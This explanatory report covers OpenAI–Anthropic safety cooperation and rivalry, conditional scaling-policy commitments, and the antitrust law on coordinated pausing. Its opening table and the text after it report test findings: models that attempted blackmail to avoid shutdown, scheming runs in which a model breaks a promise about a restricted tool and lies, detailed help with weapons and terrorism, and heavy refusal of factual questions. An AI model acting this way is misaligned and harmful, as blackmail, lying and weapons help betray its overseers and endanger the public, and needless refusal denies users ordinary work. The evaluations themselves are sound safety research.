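| Test | Run by | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret from a user | OpenAI | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
| Resisting jailbreaks, with 60 forbidden questions in about 20 versions each | OpenAI | All the reasoning models did well, with Claude scoring slightly below o3 and o4-mini |
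| Answering factual questions without web search | OpenAI | Claude refused up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini answered far more but invented more |
| Scheming, with 13 scenarios run 100 times each | OpenAI | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best; there was almost no difference between the companies |
| Helping a simulated user do harm | Anthropic | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or Claude |
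| Blackmail to avoid being shut down | Anthropic | Every model from both companies attempted it in some artificial scenarios |

In the scheming tests, OpenAI put a model under pressure to see whether it would misbehave and then lie about it. In one scenario, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that using it would give a much better result. Anthropic had Claude-based agents probe the other models in simulated conversations. It ran 50 open-ended investigations on each model, with about 100 turns in each.

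The exercise found problems with both companies' models. In simulations, the three OpenAI models that failed Anthropic's misuse test gave detailed help with drug synthesis, biological weapons and terrorist attacks, often after little more than a direct request. OpenAI replied that its next model, GPT-5, was much better in this area. In Anthropic's own tests, o3 appeared better aligned than Claude Opus 4 on most measures.

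The scores are a poor guide to which company is safer. OpenAI had developed almost all its scheming scenarios by looking for failures in its own smaller models. Staff who read the jailbreak answers concluded that most of Claude's apparent deficit came from mistakes by the automated grader, which sometimes marked a tactful refusal as a failure. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude to summarise and score its tests, and the format of most of those tests may have disadvantaged OpenAI's reasoning models.

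A larger limit is that neither company saw the other's unreleased models, as *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) also points out. The results came too late to affect the release of any model in the exercise, and OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 before publishing them. The companies also couldn't see how each other responded when their own tests found a problem. The exercise was therefore mainly evidence about competence, though it was also slight evidence of good faith, because each company published results that made its rival look better on some measures.

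### A dispute over access, and a second deal that failed

Commercial rivalry interrupted this cooperation almost at once. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Yanks OpenAI’s Access to Claude Model* reports that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude on July 29, 2025. Anthropic's terms forbade customers to use Claude to build competing products. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* cites WIRED's reporting that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding, writing and safety. Anthropic's spokesperson said that OpenAI's technical staff had also been using Anthropic's coding tools before GPT-5 launched.

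OpenAI called the decision disappointing and pointed out that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's models. Anthropic said it would keep allowing access for "benchmarking and safety evaluations", but did not make clear whether OpenAI would qualify. A month earlier, Anthropic had withdrawn most of its models from Windsurf, a coding tool that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI".

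OpenAI and Anthropic could test the safety of each other's models and fight over access in the same summer because their agreement covered only the tests. But when OpenAI asks Claude hundreds of questions about self-harm, it may be checking a safety standard, learning how to improve its own product, or both, and Anthropic cannot easily tell which from outside. The dispute gave each company a reason to doubt the other's intentions, but it did not show that either had broken a safety promise.

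OpenAI and Anthropic tried to repeat the exercise in 2026. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* first reported the talks that September, and Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a short summary in Chinese, gives the terms. Earlier in the year, the companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement to look for flaws and dangers in each other's models. Each would have had API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data. That promise would have helped with the problem of 2025, because a rival that keeps no data has less to gain commercially from a safety test.

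Ehsan (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the deal reached the contract stage and then collapsed. The 2025 exercise was voluntary and did take place, so Ehsan goes too far in concluding that no voluntary safety agreement can escape the same trap. But a company can leave a voluntary exercise whenever it becomes inconvenient, and one round of tests doesn't oblige anyone to hold another.

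### The Pentagon dispute

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether to keep its limits on how the US Department of Defense could use its models while a rival was ready to replace it. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic already supplied the military, and Goldman cites a Washington Post report that a targeting system containing Claude helped select targets during American operations in Iran. But the company would not let the department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance.

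In the last week of February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a few days to accept new terms. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reported that if the company refused, it could lose its Pentagon contracts or be labelled a "supply chain risk", which could restrict its part in defence programmes. The government might also invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct private companies for national defence.

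Some of the clearest support came from hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI, Anthropic's competitors, who signed an open letter asking their own leaders to refuse the same uses. They argued that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each one fear that another would give in, and that this could work only if the companies did not know where the others stood. Their argument describes an assurance game, and the letter was an attempt to raise p, the probability that a rival would also refuse.

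Anthropic kept its limits. On February 27, Hegseth announced that he was declaring the company a supply chain risk, and the department cut back its use of Claude. Hours later, OpenAI announced an agreement to provide models for the military's classified networks, as Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reported. Anthropic later sued the administration.

OpenAI said that it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, that its contract with the Pentagon contained limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that it had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms. Critics replied that the contract allowed a wide range of military uses, including surveillance of Americans. In a message to Anthropic's staff that soon leaked, Amodei called OpenAI's statements "mendacious" and its safeguards "safety theater", and wrote that the affair fitted a pattern he had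 often seen from Altman. He later apologised for the message's tone.

Amodei treated the agreement as proof of bad intentions, but OpenAI's leaders may have believed that a supplier with some limits was better than one with none, especially as other companies had already signed broader agreements with the Pentagon. But every company can reason this way. If each expects another to take the contract, each has a reason to take it first on slightly better terms, and the government has little need to accept anyone's limits.

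OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon weakened Anthropic's position, whatever OpenAI intended. A refusal puts pressure on a customer only if the customer cannot easily go elsewhere, and the Pentagon found a replacement within hours. A joint refusal by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have been much harder to punish, because the government would have had to do without most of the best models. Employees at these companies asked for something close to this, but OpenAI signed the agreement.

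### Whether customers rewarded Anthropic

The public responded much more favourably to Anthropic than the government did. Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store download chart in the days after the refusal. By early March, Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) had passed $19 billion. Goldman reported that it had grown by 36% in two weeks and nearly tripled since the end of 2025. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $25 billion, up 17% over roughly the first two months of the year.

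Much of that growth probably had causes other than the dispute. The two weeks began before Hegseth applied the label, and Goldman attributes Anthropic's growth partly to demand for its coding models. The downloads are better evidence of a reaction to the dispute, although free downloads bring in little money and the attention could fade.

Still, customers did not abandon a company for refusing a powerful client, and many seem to have liked the refusal. In the two-company game, this corresponds to b, the private reward for keeping a norm when the other company does not. The reward was unusually large because the norm was easy to understand and the refusal was front-page news.

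Anthropic also had an interest in making the contrast between the companies look as stark as possible. According to To Vima's account, staff internally describe Anthropic's brand as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals, and Amodei has compared those rivals to tobacco companies. Anthropic's Super Bowl ads in February mocked OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT, and Altman called the campaign "clearly dishonest". In a race to the top, a company that wins customers by being more trustworthy than its rivals profits when people distrust those rivals, even though it may later need them as partners in a shared standard.

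The dispute gave other companies good evidence that Anthropic could keep a promise under heavy government pressure, but not that it would keep all its promises. On February 24, three days before Hegseth's announcement, the company had weakened its pledge to hold back dangerous models. Anthropic lost a customer by refusing the Pentagon, but its research did not slow down. If it had paused training, it could have lost its place among the leading developers. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that all the companies "succumb to the incentives". In his view, they could have avoided the problem years earlier by asking lawmakers to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

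## Safety commitments that depend on what competitors do, 2025 to April 2026

In the week of the Pentagon's ultimatum, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy so that its strongest promises to hold back dangerous models applied only in certain competitive situations. OpenAI had published a provision with a similar purpose ten months earlier. Both are conditional commitments, promises whose force depends on what competitors do. Such commitments reduce a company's risk of being the only one to keep a burdensome norm, but they require someone to judge what competitors are doing.

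### OpenAI's provision for less careful rivals

On April 15, 2025, OpenAI updated the safety policy it had introduced in 2023. The updated *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of "severe harm", meaning death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI promised not to release a model with "High" capabilities in a dangerous area until it had adequate safeguards. At the "Critical" level, where a model could, for example, help an expert create a highly dangerous new pathogen, OpenAI promised to halt development until it had specified what safeguards would be adequate.

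In its announcement of the update, OpenAI added an exception. If another frontier developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards", OpenAI might adjust its own requirements. It said that it would first confirm rigorously that the risks had actually changed, and that it would also:

- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
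- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's

There is a reasonable case for making safety commitments depend on what competitors do. If a dangerous ability is already available elsewhere, blocking it in one more model may inconvenience honest researchers without stopping many attackers. The conditions also make it harder to weaken a safeguard quietly, since employees and regulators would hear about it.

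But OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met these conditions. Its leaders decide on safeguards, with advice from an internal group and oversight from a board committee. The minimum it set is also fairly low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attempts to get help with a weapon, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 50%. Many attackers would switch to the rival's model, so OpenAI could argue that cutting its own figure to 60% would add little risk. It would still be more protective than the rival. Every other developer could reason the same way, and safeguards across the industry could weaken towards the level of the least careful developer. None of the conditions requires OpenAI to restore its old safeguards if the rival improves.

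The provision was among the parts of the update that drew criticism, as Fortune (2025) reported.

### Escape clauses in earlier policies

METR suggested an exception for careless rivals when it first proposed frontier safety policies in 2023, because it worried that cautious developers would otherwise slow down while incautious ones rushed ahead. The clause, reproduced in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), would have let a company keep building more powerful models if it thought that the risks from other developers were unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The company would have had to warn its employees, its board and governments that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe.

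Anthropic's first policy, also from 2023, had a much narrower exception. GovAI points out that it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version broadened the exception, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then also press the US government to act.

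Meta's "uniquely enable" test works a little like such an exception, since a rival's release might move a Meta model below the threshold.

Anthropic's exception was in a footnote, and many people took the policy to be unconditional. According to GovAI, Anthropic gave the impression that its promise to pause was binding and did not correct that impression. Some critics said employees had repeatedly told them that the company was binding itself so that it could not back out later. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the policy's rewrite, agrees that Anthropic was responsible for that impression but says the company had always been able to revise the policy.

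### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's earlier promise covered its own models, regardless of what other developers built. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If the safeguards were not ready, the company would have to pause.

Version 3.0, which Anthropic published on February 24, 2026, removed this language. It separated what the company planned to do regardless of what its rivals did from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic said it would promote the industry-wide recommendations but could not commit to following them on its own. The table summarises both lists as they stand in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

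| Danger | What Anthropic plans regardless of rivals | What it recommends for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as its current ones, including classifiers | A strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help with new kinds of such weapons | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers | The same argument, but for well-funded attackers |
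| Misaligned AI in important roles | Report on its models' abilities, its monitoring and the risk | A strong argument that AI will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| AI that automates AI research | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, and reports that outsiders review | A strong argument that neither state-backed attackers nor insiders, including the chief executive, could use the AI to cause a catastrophe, and that the AI is unlikely to cause one itself |

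Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will meet its own recommendations for known weapons and misaligned AI. The difference between its plans and its recommendations matters most for automated research, where the plan is a list of projects and the recommendation is a safety standard. A company could complete every project and still not meet the standard.

The rewrite also weakened Anthropic's future commitments on security. The old policy's higher levels included protection against theft by governments, but GovAI notes that this now appears only among the recommendations. Anthropic argued that some of the old requirements might be impossible for one company to meet. It cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

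Trust could make this norm easier to meet. Under Anthropic's recommendations, developers that belonged to a credible common safety regime would not have to guard against one another stealing their models, so each could design its security against fewer potential attackers.

Anthropic replaced the old promise with nonbinding public safety goals and a Risk Report every three to six months. If Anthropic thinks the risk from the industry's AI is high but goes ahead partly because rivals' systems would pose much of that risk anyway, it must publish a comparison with competitors, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors, must both approve the report. These requirements preserve some of the warning that METR wanted,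 though a report is easier to ignore than a halt in development.

### What Anthropic promises about competitors

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on April 2, has an appendix listing the situations in which the company's promises depend on its competitors.

| Situation | Evidence needed | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and is ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and release as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
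| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or soon will, can make such an argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that it is significantly better and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay anything |

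In Version 3.1, a model counted as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if automation had probably doubled the pace of AI progress. The first two promises do not apply below that threshold, even to a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

The promise to delay when Anthropic is ahead resembles the result of the 2013 race model, in which the leader can take precautions in proportion to its lead. If Anthropic is three months ahead but needs a year to make its model safe, the delay will use up its lead, and the promise will lapse with most of the work unfinished. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the promise may also seldom apply.

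Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors would no longer apply if one developer close to a highly capable model stayed outside the shared standard. Anthropic would then have no obligation under this promise to match even the competitors that met the standard.

The promise to copy better safeguards applies at any level of capability, and takes effect even if only a single competitor has better safeguards. GovAI welcomed it as support for a race to the top and hoped other companies would make similar promises. The promise covers affordable improvements, which are also the ones that competition spreads most easily.

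The appendix contains no specific promise for the case that worries Anthropic most, in which a close rival has a highly capable model and weak safeguards. Anthropic has not promised either to continue or to stop development in that case. The Star's *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers*, a Bloomberg report, slightly overstates the change by saying that Anthropic would no longer delay dangerous development if it lacked a significant lead. After readers said that the text was unclear, Anthropic stated in Version 3.1 that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. It wrote that it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. A competitor deciding whether to pause cannot rely on that.

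Later versions left the three situations unchanged. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more control over outside reviews, and 3.3 revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4, from July, made it harder for a model to count as highly capable. Progress now had to be twice as fast as the fastest pace Anthropic had observed over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Further acceleration also had to be likely, whereas before it only had to be possible. The promises that depend on this term may therefore take effect later than they would have in April. Anthropic still listed 3.4 as current on December 2, 2026.

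*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that on November 10 Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold for automated research. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications", so rivals could not tell whether any of the promises about competitors had come into force.

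### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic justified the rewrite by arguing that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one company paused to improve its safeguards while the others carried on, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

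Anthropic argues that a lone pause would leave the rest of the world worse off, as well as the company that pauses. This is a stronger claim than a low S in the two-company game, which means only that a lone pause would be bad for business.

Whether a careful company makes the world less safe by pausing depends on how much it influences its rivals. Suppose five developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the chance that at least one does is about 23%. If one drops out and the others don't change, the total falls to about 19%. The withdrawal makes the world less safe only if it causes the other four's risk to rise above about 6.2% each. If the company that leaves had a risk of only 1%, its departure removes less risk, and the others' would have to rise only to about 5.2%. Anthropic's argument is therefore stronger the safer it is than its rivals and the more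 it influences them. These numbers also assume the pause is permanent, and a short pause would probably reduce a company's influence only slightly.

Karnofsky gives a more practical reason. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the old policy's higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the models from state-backed thieves by then without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting their use so much that the effect would be similar. Staff had a strong reason to conclude that a model had not crossed a threshold if declaring that it had would stop the company's work. A softer promise might therefore lead to more honest assessments of risk.

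He also doubts that one company pausing alone would persuade others to act. Anthropic had found that its tests could neither rule out nor prove serious biological risks, and he thinks pausing on such evidence would probably look like "crying wolf". He accepts that a unilateral pause to warn others might someday be the best option, but does not want to commit to one in advance.

Anthropic's official explanation described a collective action problem, in which developers would do better by acting together. Karnofsky disagrees on this point. He writes that he doesn't "think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem", and he finds it implausible that the rest of the industry would slow down even if Anthropic did. If he is right, more trust between companies would not be enough, because some of them would race regardless of what the others did.

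Semafor reported that Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis had both suggested early in 2026 that no single AI company could slow down without involvement from regulators. Axios reported that Hassabis has also warned of "race conditions" leading to reckless decisions and called for global cooperation. If each man would slow down provided the other did, their companies are in something like an assurance game, and saying so publicly should help. But saying that one would slow down if it were possible requires no sacrifice, and each company can point to the other as the reason it can't.

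The old, stricter promises did achieve something. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks without something very much like its policy. The work involved many departments with other priorities, and the policy gave them a common requirement to meet before release. He believes public goals can have much the same effect, because a company will work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing them. That may be true of goals that take a few months of engineering, but it is less likely to be true of a pause, because a company could decide that falling behind would be much worse than the embarrassment.

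Anthropic held back somewhat on its own in November 2026 by pausing general releases, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). In the essay announcing the pause, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The pause in releases is compatible with his objection to pausing development, since a company can delay by weeks without necessarily losing its place among the leaders. But the delay suggests that one company can do more by itself than the February argument implied.

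### Whether the rewrite gave rivals an excuse

GovAI's researchers at first viewed the new policy rather negatively because they thought dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking the old promise would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. An actual pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic believed its own warnings. A report that called the risk unacceptable and then justified going ahead would not have the same effect.

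They became more positive after studying the policy closely. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest account of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They also valued the Risk Reports, which cover some models used only inside Anthropic. But they pointed out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports. It could have promised more without waiting for anyone else, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

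Their main worry about the rest of the industry was that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse. Many had modelled their policies on Anthropic's, and if Anthropic said that a promise to pause was unrealistic, they could drop theirs too, without adding the new reports and goals.

Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute blamed the companies for the competitive pressure they cited. "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place," he told Axios, arguing that they had stalled meaningful regulation for years. The charge applies less to Anthropic than to some other companies, because Anthropic has asked for regulation since 2023. But GovAI argues that if only collective action can solve the problem, as Anthropic says, the company should push hard for laws that bind everyone, and that its efforts seemed to fall short of that.

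There is little sign so far that rivals quickly copied Anthropic's rewrite. OpenAI's provision was already ten months old, so it was not based on Anthropic's. Later in 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fitted new laws in California and the EU. OpenAI said there that its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In July, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers marked companies down for weakening earlier promises to pause, but Anthropic's own change may account for part of that. New legal requirements were also leading companies to revise their policies at the time, so the effect of Anthropic's decision is hard to isolate.

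### Two kinds of conditional promise

A company can promise to adopt a burdensome safeguard only after its rivals do, or it can adopt the safeguard from the start but reserve the right to drop it if a rival does.

GovAI describes Anthropic's old policy as starting from a high level of protection that Anthropic could lower if competitors did not have similar safeguards. The new policy starts from a lower level, which Anthropic raises if others raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. OpenAI's provision is a cautious version of Anthropic's old approach, since OpenAI said only that it might adjust its safeguards.

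Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic supported a pause in AI development on the condition that several other leading developers, from more than one country, stopped on the same terms.

If every company waits for its competitors to adopt a safeguard first, none of them adopts it, even if they would all like to. Requiring convincing evidence from every competitor makes this worse. If each of four competitors independently has an 80% chance of producing such evidence, the chance that all four do is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

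"I will stop if you stop" avoids this, because the safeguard is already in place. Its weakness is that a company may drop the safeguard by mistake. Suppose two companies both keep a norm, and each has promised to abandon it if the other does. They make six releases between them, and each release carries an independent 10% chance that the other company will wrongly see it as a lapse. The chance that all six pass without a mistake is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. The chance of at least one false trigger is therefore

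1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%.

The norm would have almost a 50% chance of collapsing, even though both companies had kept their word. The first mistake would also be hard to detect afterwards, because once one company drops the norm in response to an imaginary lapse, the other sees a real one and drops it too.

Such mistakes are easy to make. In the 2025 tests of Claude, OpenAI's staff caught the automated grader's errors by reading the answers. They might have checked less thoroughly if Claude's failing a test had allowed OpenAI to cut its own costs.

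If the companies in the example abandoned the norm only after two apparent lapses, the chance of a false trigger over six releases would fall to about 11%. But a company could then cheat once without consequences, which would leave the other more exposed. OpenAI's promise to confirm rigorously that the risks have changed could also reduce false triggers, and its promise to stay more protective than the rival would limit the damage from those that still occur.

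Independent assessors could reduce false alarms without giving any company a chance to cheat unpunished. Suppose two assessors examined each release, each with a 10% chance of wrongly reporting a lapse, and the companies acted only if both reported one. If their mistakes were independent, the chance of a false alarm over six releases would be about 6%. The chance would be higher if both assessors relied on the same flawed test. They would also need enough access to recognise a real lapse.

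## Whether rivals may agree on safety, and who would check them, November 2025 to July 2026

Companies might break the law by turning their conditional promises into a joint agreement to hold back dangerous models. American courts are suspicious of agreements between competitors, especially agreements to sell less. Even a lawful agreement would need someone to check that each company was keeping it. In 2026, legal researchers and members of Congress worked on the legal problem, while the heads of the three leading developers each proposed who should do the checking.

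### What antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Customers depend on competitors to undercut one another. If one of a town's two bakeries bakes less bread, the other can sell more, and the price may hardly change. If both agree to bake less, customers have nowhere else to go and the price rises. A company can therefore usually decide on its own to make less of something, but it takes a legal risk if it agrees with a competitor to make less.

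Courts judge most such agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering the companies' reasons, because those kinds are so likely to harm customers. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up a market or limit output.

A safety argument might fail even under the rule of reason. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, describes a case in which an association of engineers banned competitive bidding among its members. The association argued that competing on price would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act rests on the assumption that competition produces better results. AI companies that defended a pause by saying that racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument.

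Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, thinks courts might treat AI more leniently, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought anything from the companies. But a company's lawyers have to consider the years of litigation before a ruling. Private plaintiffs can win three times their losses, so if a delay cost customers $1 billion, the companies could owe $3 billion. State attorneys general can also sue, even if the federal government does not.

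In the two-company game, the risk of a lawsuit over a joint pause lowers R, the payoff to each company when both keep the norm. If R falls from 4 to 3, the trust needed rises from 2/3 to 1, so each company must be certain that the other will keep the norm. If the legal risk is slightly greater, R falls below T, the payoff for breaking the norm while the other company keeps it. The assurance game then becomes a prisoner's dilemma, which trust alone cannot solve.

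### Four kinds of cooperation

Felstead's longer paper from November 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, covers four antitrust concerns: limiting output, fixing prices, dividing markets, and exchanging commercially sensitive information. How far they apply depends on what the companies do together.

| Kind of cooperation | Main concern | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
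| Sharing information about threats | Companies may also learn each other's plans | Fairly low |
| Testing each other's models | Tests of unreleased models reveal future products | Low for released models, less certain for others |
| Setting a common standard for releases | The standard may keep products or competitors off the market | Depends on whether companies bind one another to it |
| Pausing together | The companies agree to limit output | Highest |

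A company that warns its rivals about a new jailbreak does not restrict what anyone can sell. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (March 2026), Felstead sees some merit in the argument that this exemption covers some AI safety research, but recommends that Congress say so explicitly. The antitrust risk would grow if a warning also revealed when a company planned to release its next model.

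Joint testing already has some protection too. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge qualifying research ventures by the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss. Felstead thinks well-drafted safety projects could qualify, since the act covers experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research. He suggests that fear of regulators may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models in 2025. Commercial secrecy seems at least as likely a reason, and it would remain if the law changed.

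It is hard to tell how much cooperation antitrust law prevents. The International Center for Law & Economics points out that the damage lies mainly in projects that companies narrow, delay or abandon, which outsiders rarely hear about. Companies can also use the law as an excuse to avoid cooperation they never wanted.

A common release standard could range from a shared test to a binding rule. Companies could publish a test for biological risk and each decide what to do with the results, which would restrict nobody. But if they promised one another to withhold every model that failed, they would be agreeing to limit output. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of antitrust experts' opinions, one expert thought that a standards organisation could work under existing law. Another warned that industries had often used safety as a pretext for standards that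 restricted competition.

A joint pause carries the most legal risk because it is an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products. The research act does not help, since it excludes agreements that restrict output. For a pause to be effective, companies would need to make firm commitments, notify one another of dangerous results, allow inspections and punish any that continued development or releases. Felstead points out that these measures are also evidence of an illegal agreement.

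OpenAI's Charter could raise the same problem. Its promise to stop competing with a careful project close to AGI might count as a decision by one company. But OpenAI also promised to assist that project, and the other company would presumably have to accept the help. Felstead argues that the promise could therefore become an unlawful agreement to restrict output once OpenAI tried to carry it out. This legal risk gives rivals another reason to doubt that OpenAI would keep the promise.

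### Four ways to pause together

The most detailed plan for a joint pause predates this legal debate. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett proposed in *Coordinated pausing*, a paper for GovAI, that developers pause when a test finds a sufficiently dangerous ability in any of their models. The developer of that model would stop training and releasing it and similar models, restrict access to similar models already in use, and stop publishing related research. Other developers would hear of the result and do the same. They would all resume once they had investigated the danger and put adequate safeguards in place.

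Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who has power over the companies.

| Version | Who detects a dangerous result | Who must stop | What happens to a company that continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | The developer or an outside tester, who publishes the result | Nobody, though the public may press all developers to stop | It faces public criticism |
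| Pausing agreement | An outside tester; the developer then tells the others | Every company that signed, for similar models | It pays a penalty set in the contract |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor that tests every participant's models and tells the others | Every participant, for similar models | It breaks its contract with the auditor and may owe damages |
| Legal requirement | An outside auditor, which the law obliges developers to hire | The developer whose model failed; a regulator asks others to stop similar work | The regulator can investigate and fine it |

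Voluntary pausing carries little antitrust risk because the companies make no agreement with each other. But a developer that runs its own tests can design them so that its models pass. Alaga and Schuett would prefer any of the other versions.

A company might break a pausing agreement if the penalty was less than it could earn by carrying on. If it could earn $2 billion and the penalty was $500 million, it would come out $1.5 billion ahead. Alaga and Schuett suggested linking penalties to revenue to prevent this. They also wanted the Frontier Model Forum to make pausing a condition of membership. The forum's 2025 agreement on voluntary information sharing was much weaker.

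A mutual auditor would apply the same tests to every company, and the companies would not have to exchange secrets or accuse one another of cheating. Alaga and Schuett thought this version came closest to being both useful and achievable. They hoped a third party would avoid some antitrust problems, though they said they were not experts in antitrust law. Felstead considers this arrangement easier to defend than a direct agreement, but still risky, because one company's failed test would stop another from selling its product.

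A legal requirement largely removes the antitrust problem, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Alaga and Schuett wanted governments to introduce one eventually, but expected it to take time and worried that companies would lobby to weaken it. Felstead calls legislation the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

False alarms are a problem for every version that binds companies. Suppose four developers each test two models a year, and each test has an independent 5% chance of wrongly finding a dangerous ability. A developer that paused only for its own results would face a false alarm in about 10% of years. If any such result stopped all four, that would rise to about 34% (1 − 0.95⁸). To limit false alarms, Alaga and Schuett wanted a high threshold for pausing, but one set too high would miss real dangers. They left the threshold's level and the definition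 of a "similar" model for later research.

Companies could also abuse the scheme. A developer that had fallen behind might welcome a pause to catch up, and a leader might dishonestly trigger one to delay its rivals. An auditor that serves every company is harder to manipulate than a company's own staff, but its decisions could cost those companies billions of dollars. They would have to trust the auditor a great deal, even if they needed to trust one another less.

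### The Banks and Schiff bill

On July 23, 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill to remove some of the legal risk. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) presented it mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage. One concern was distillation, in which a company trains a cheaper model on the output of a more advanced one.

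The text of the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers much more than espionage. It would exempt two kinds of cooperation between companies from antitrust law. They could exchange information or assistance to deal with an AI security risk, and they could agree to delay or limit the release, use, development, training or testing of AI to reduce such a risk. Before starting a joint delay, they would have to send the Justice Department written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction, but they would not need its approval.

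The sponsors' summary, in the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), mentions only delays in deploying high-risk models, but the bill would also cover a joint pause in training. The risks that could justify such a pause include help with weapons of mass destruction, serious damage to critical infrastructure, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself in ways that create such dangers.

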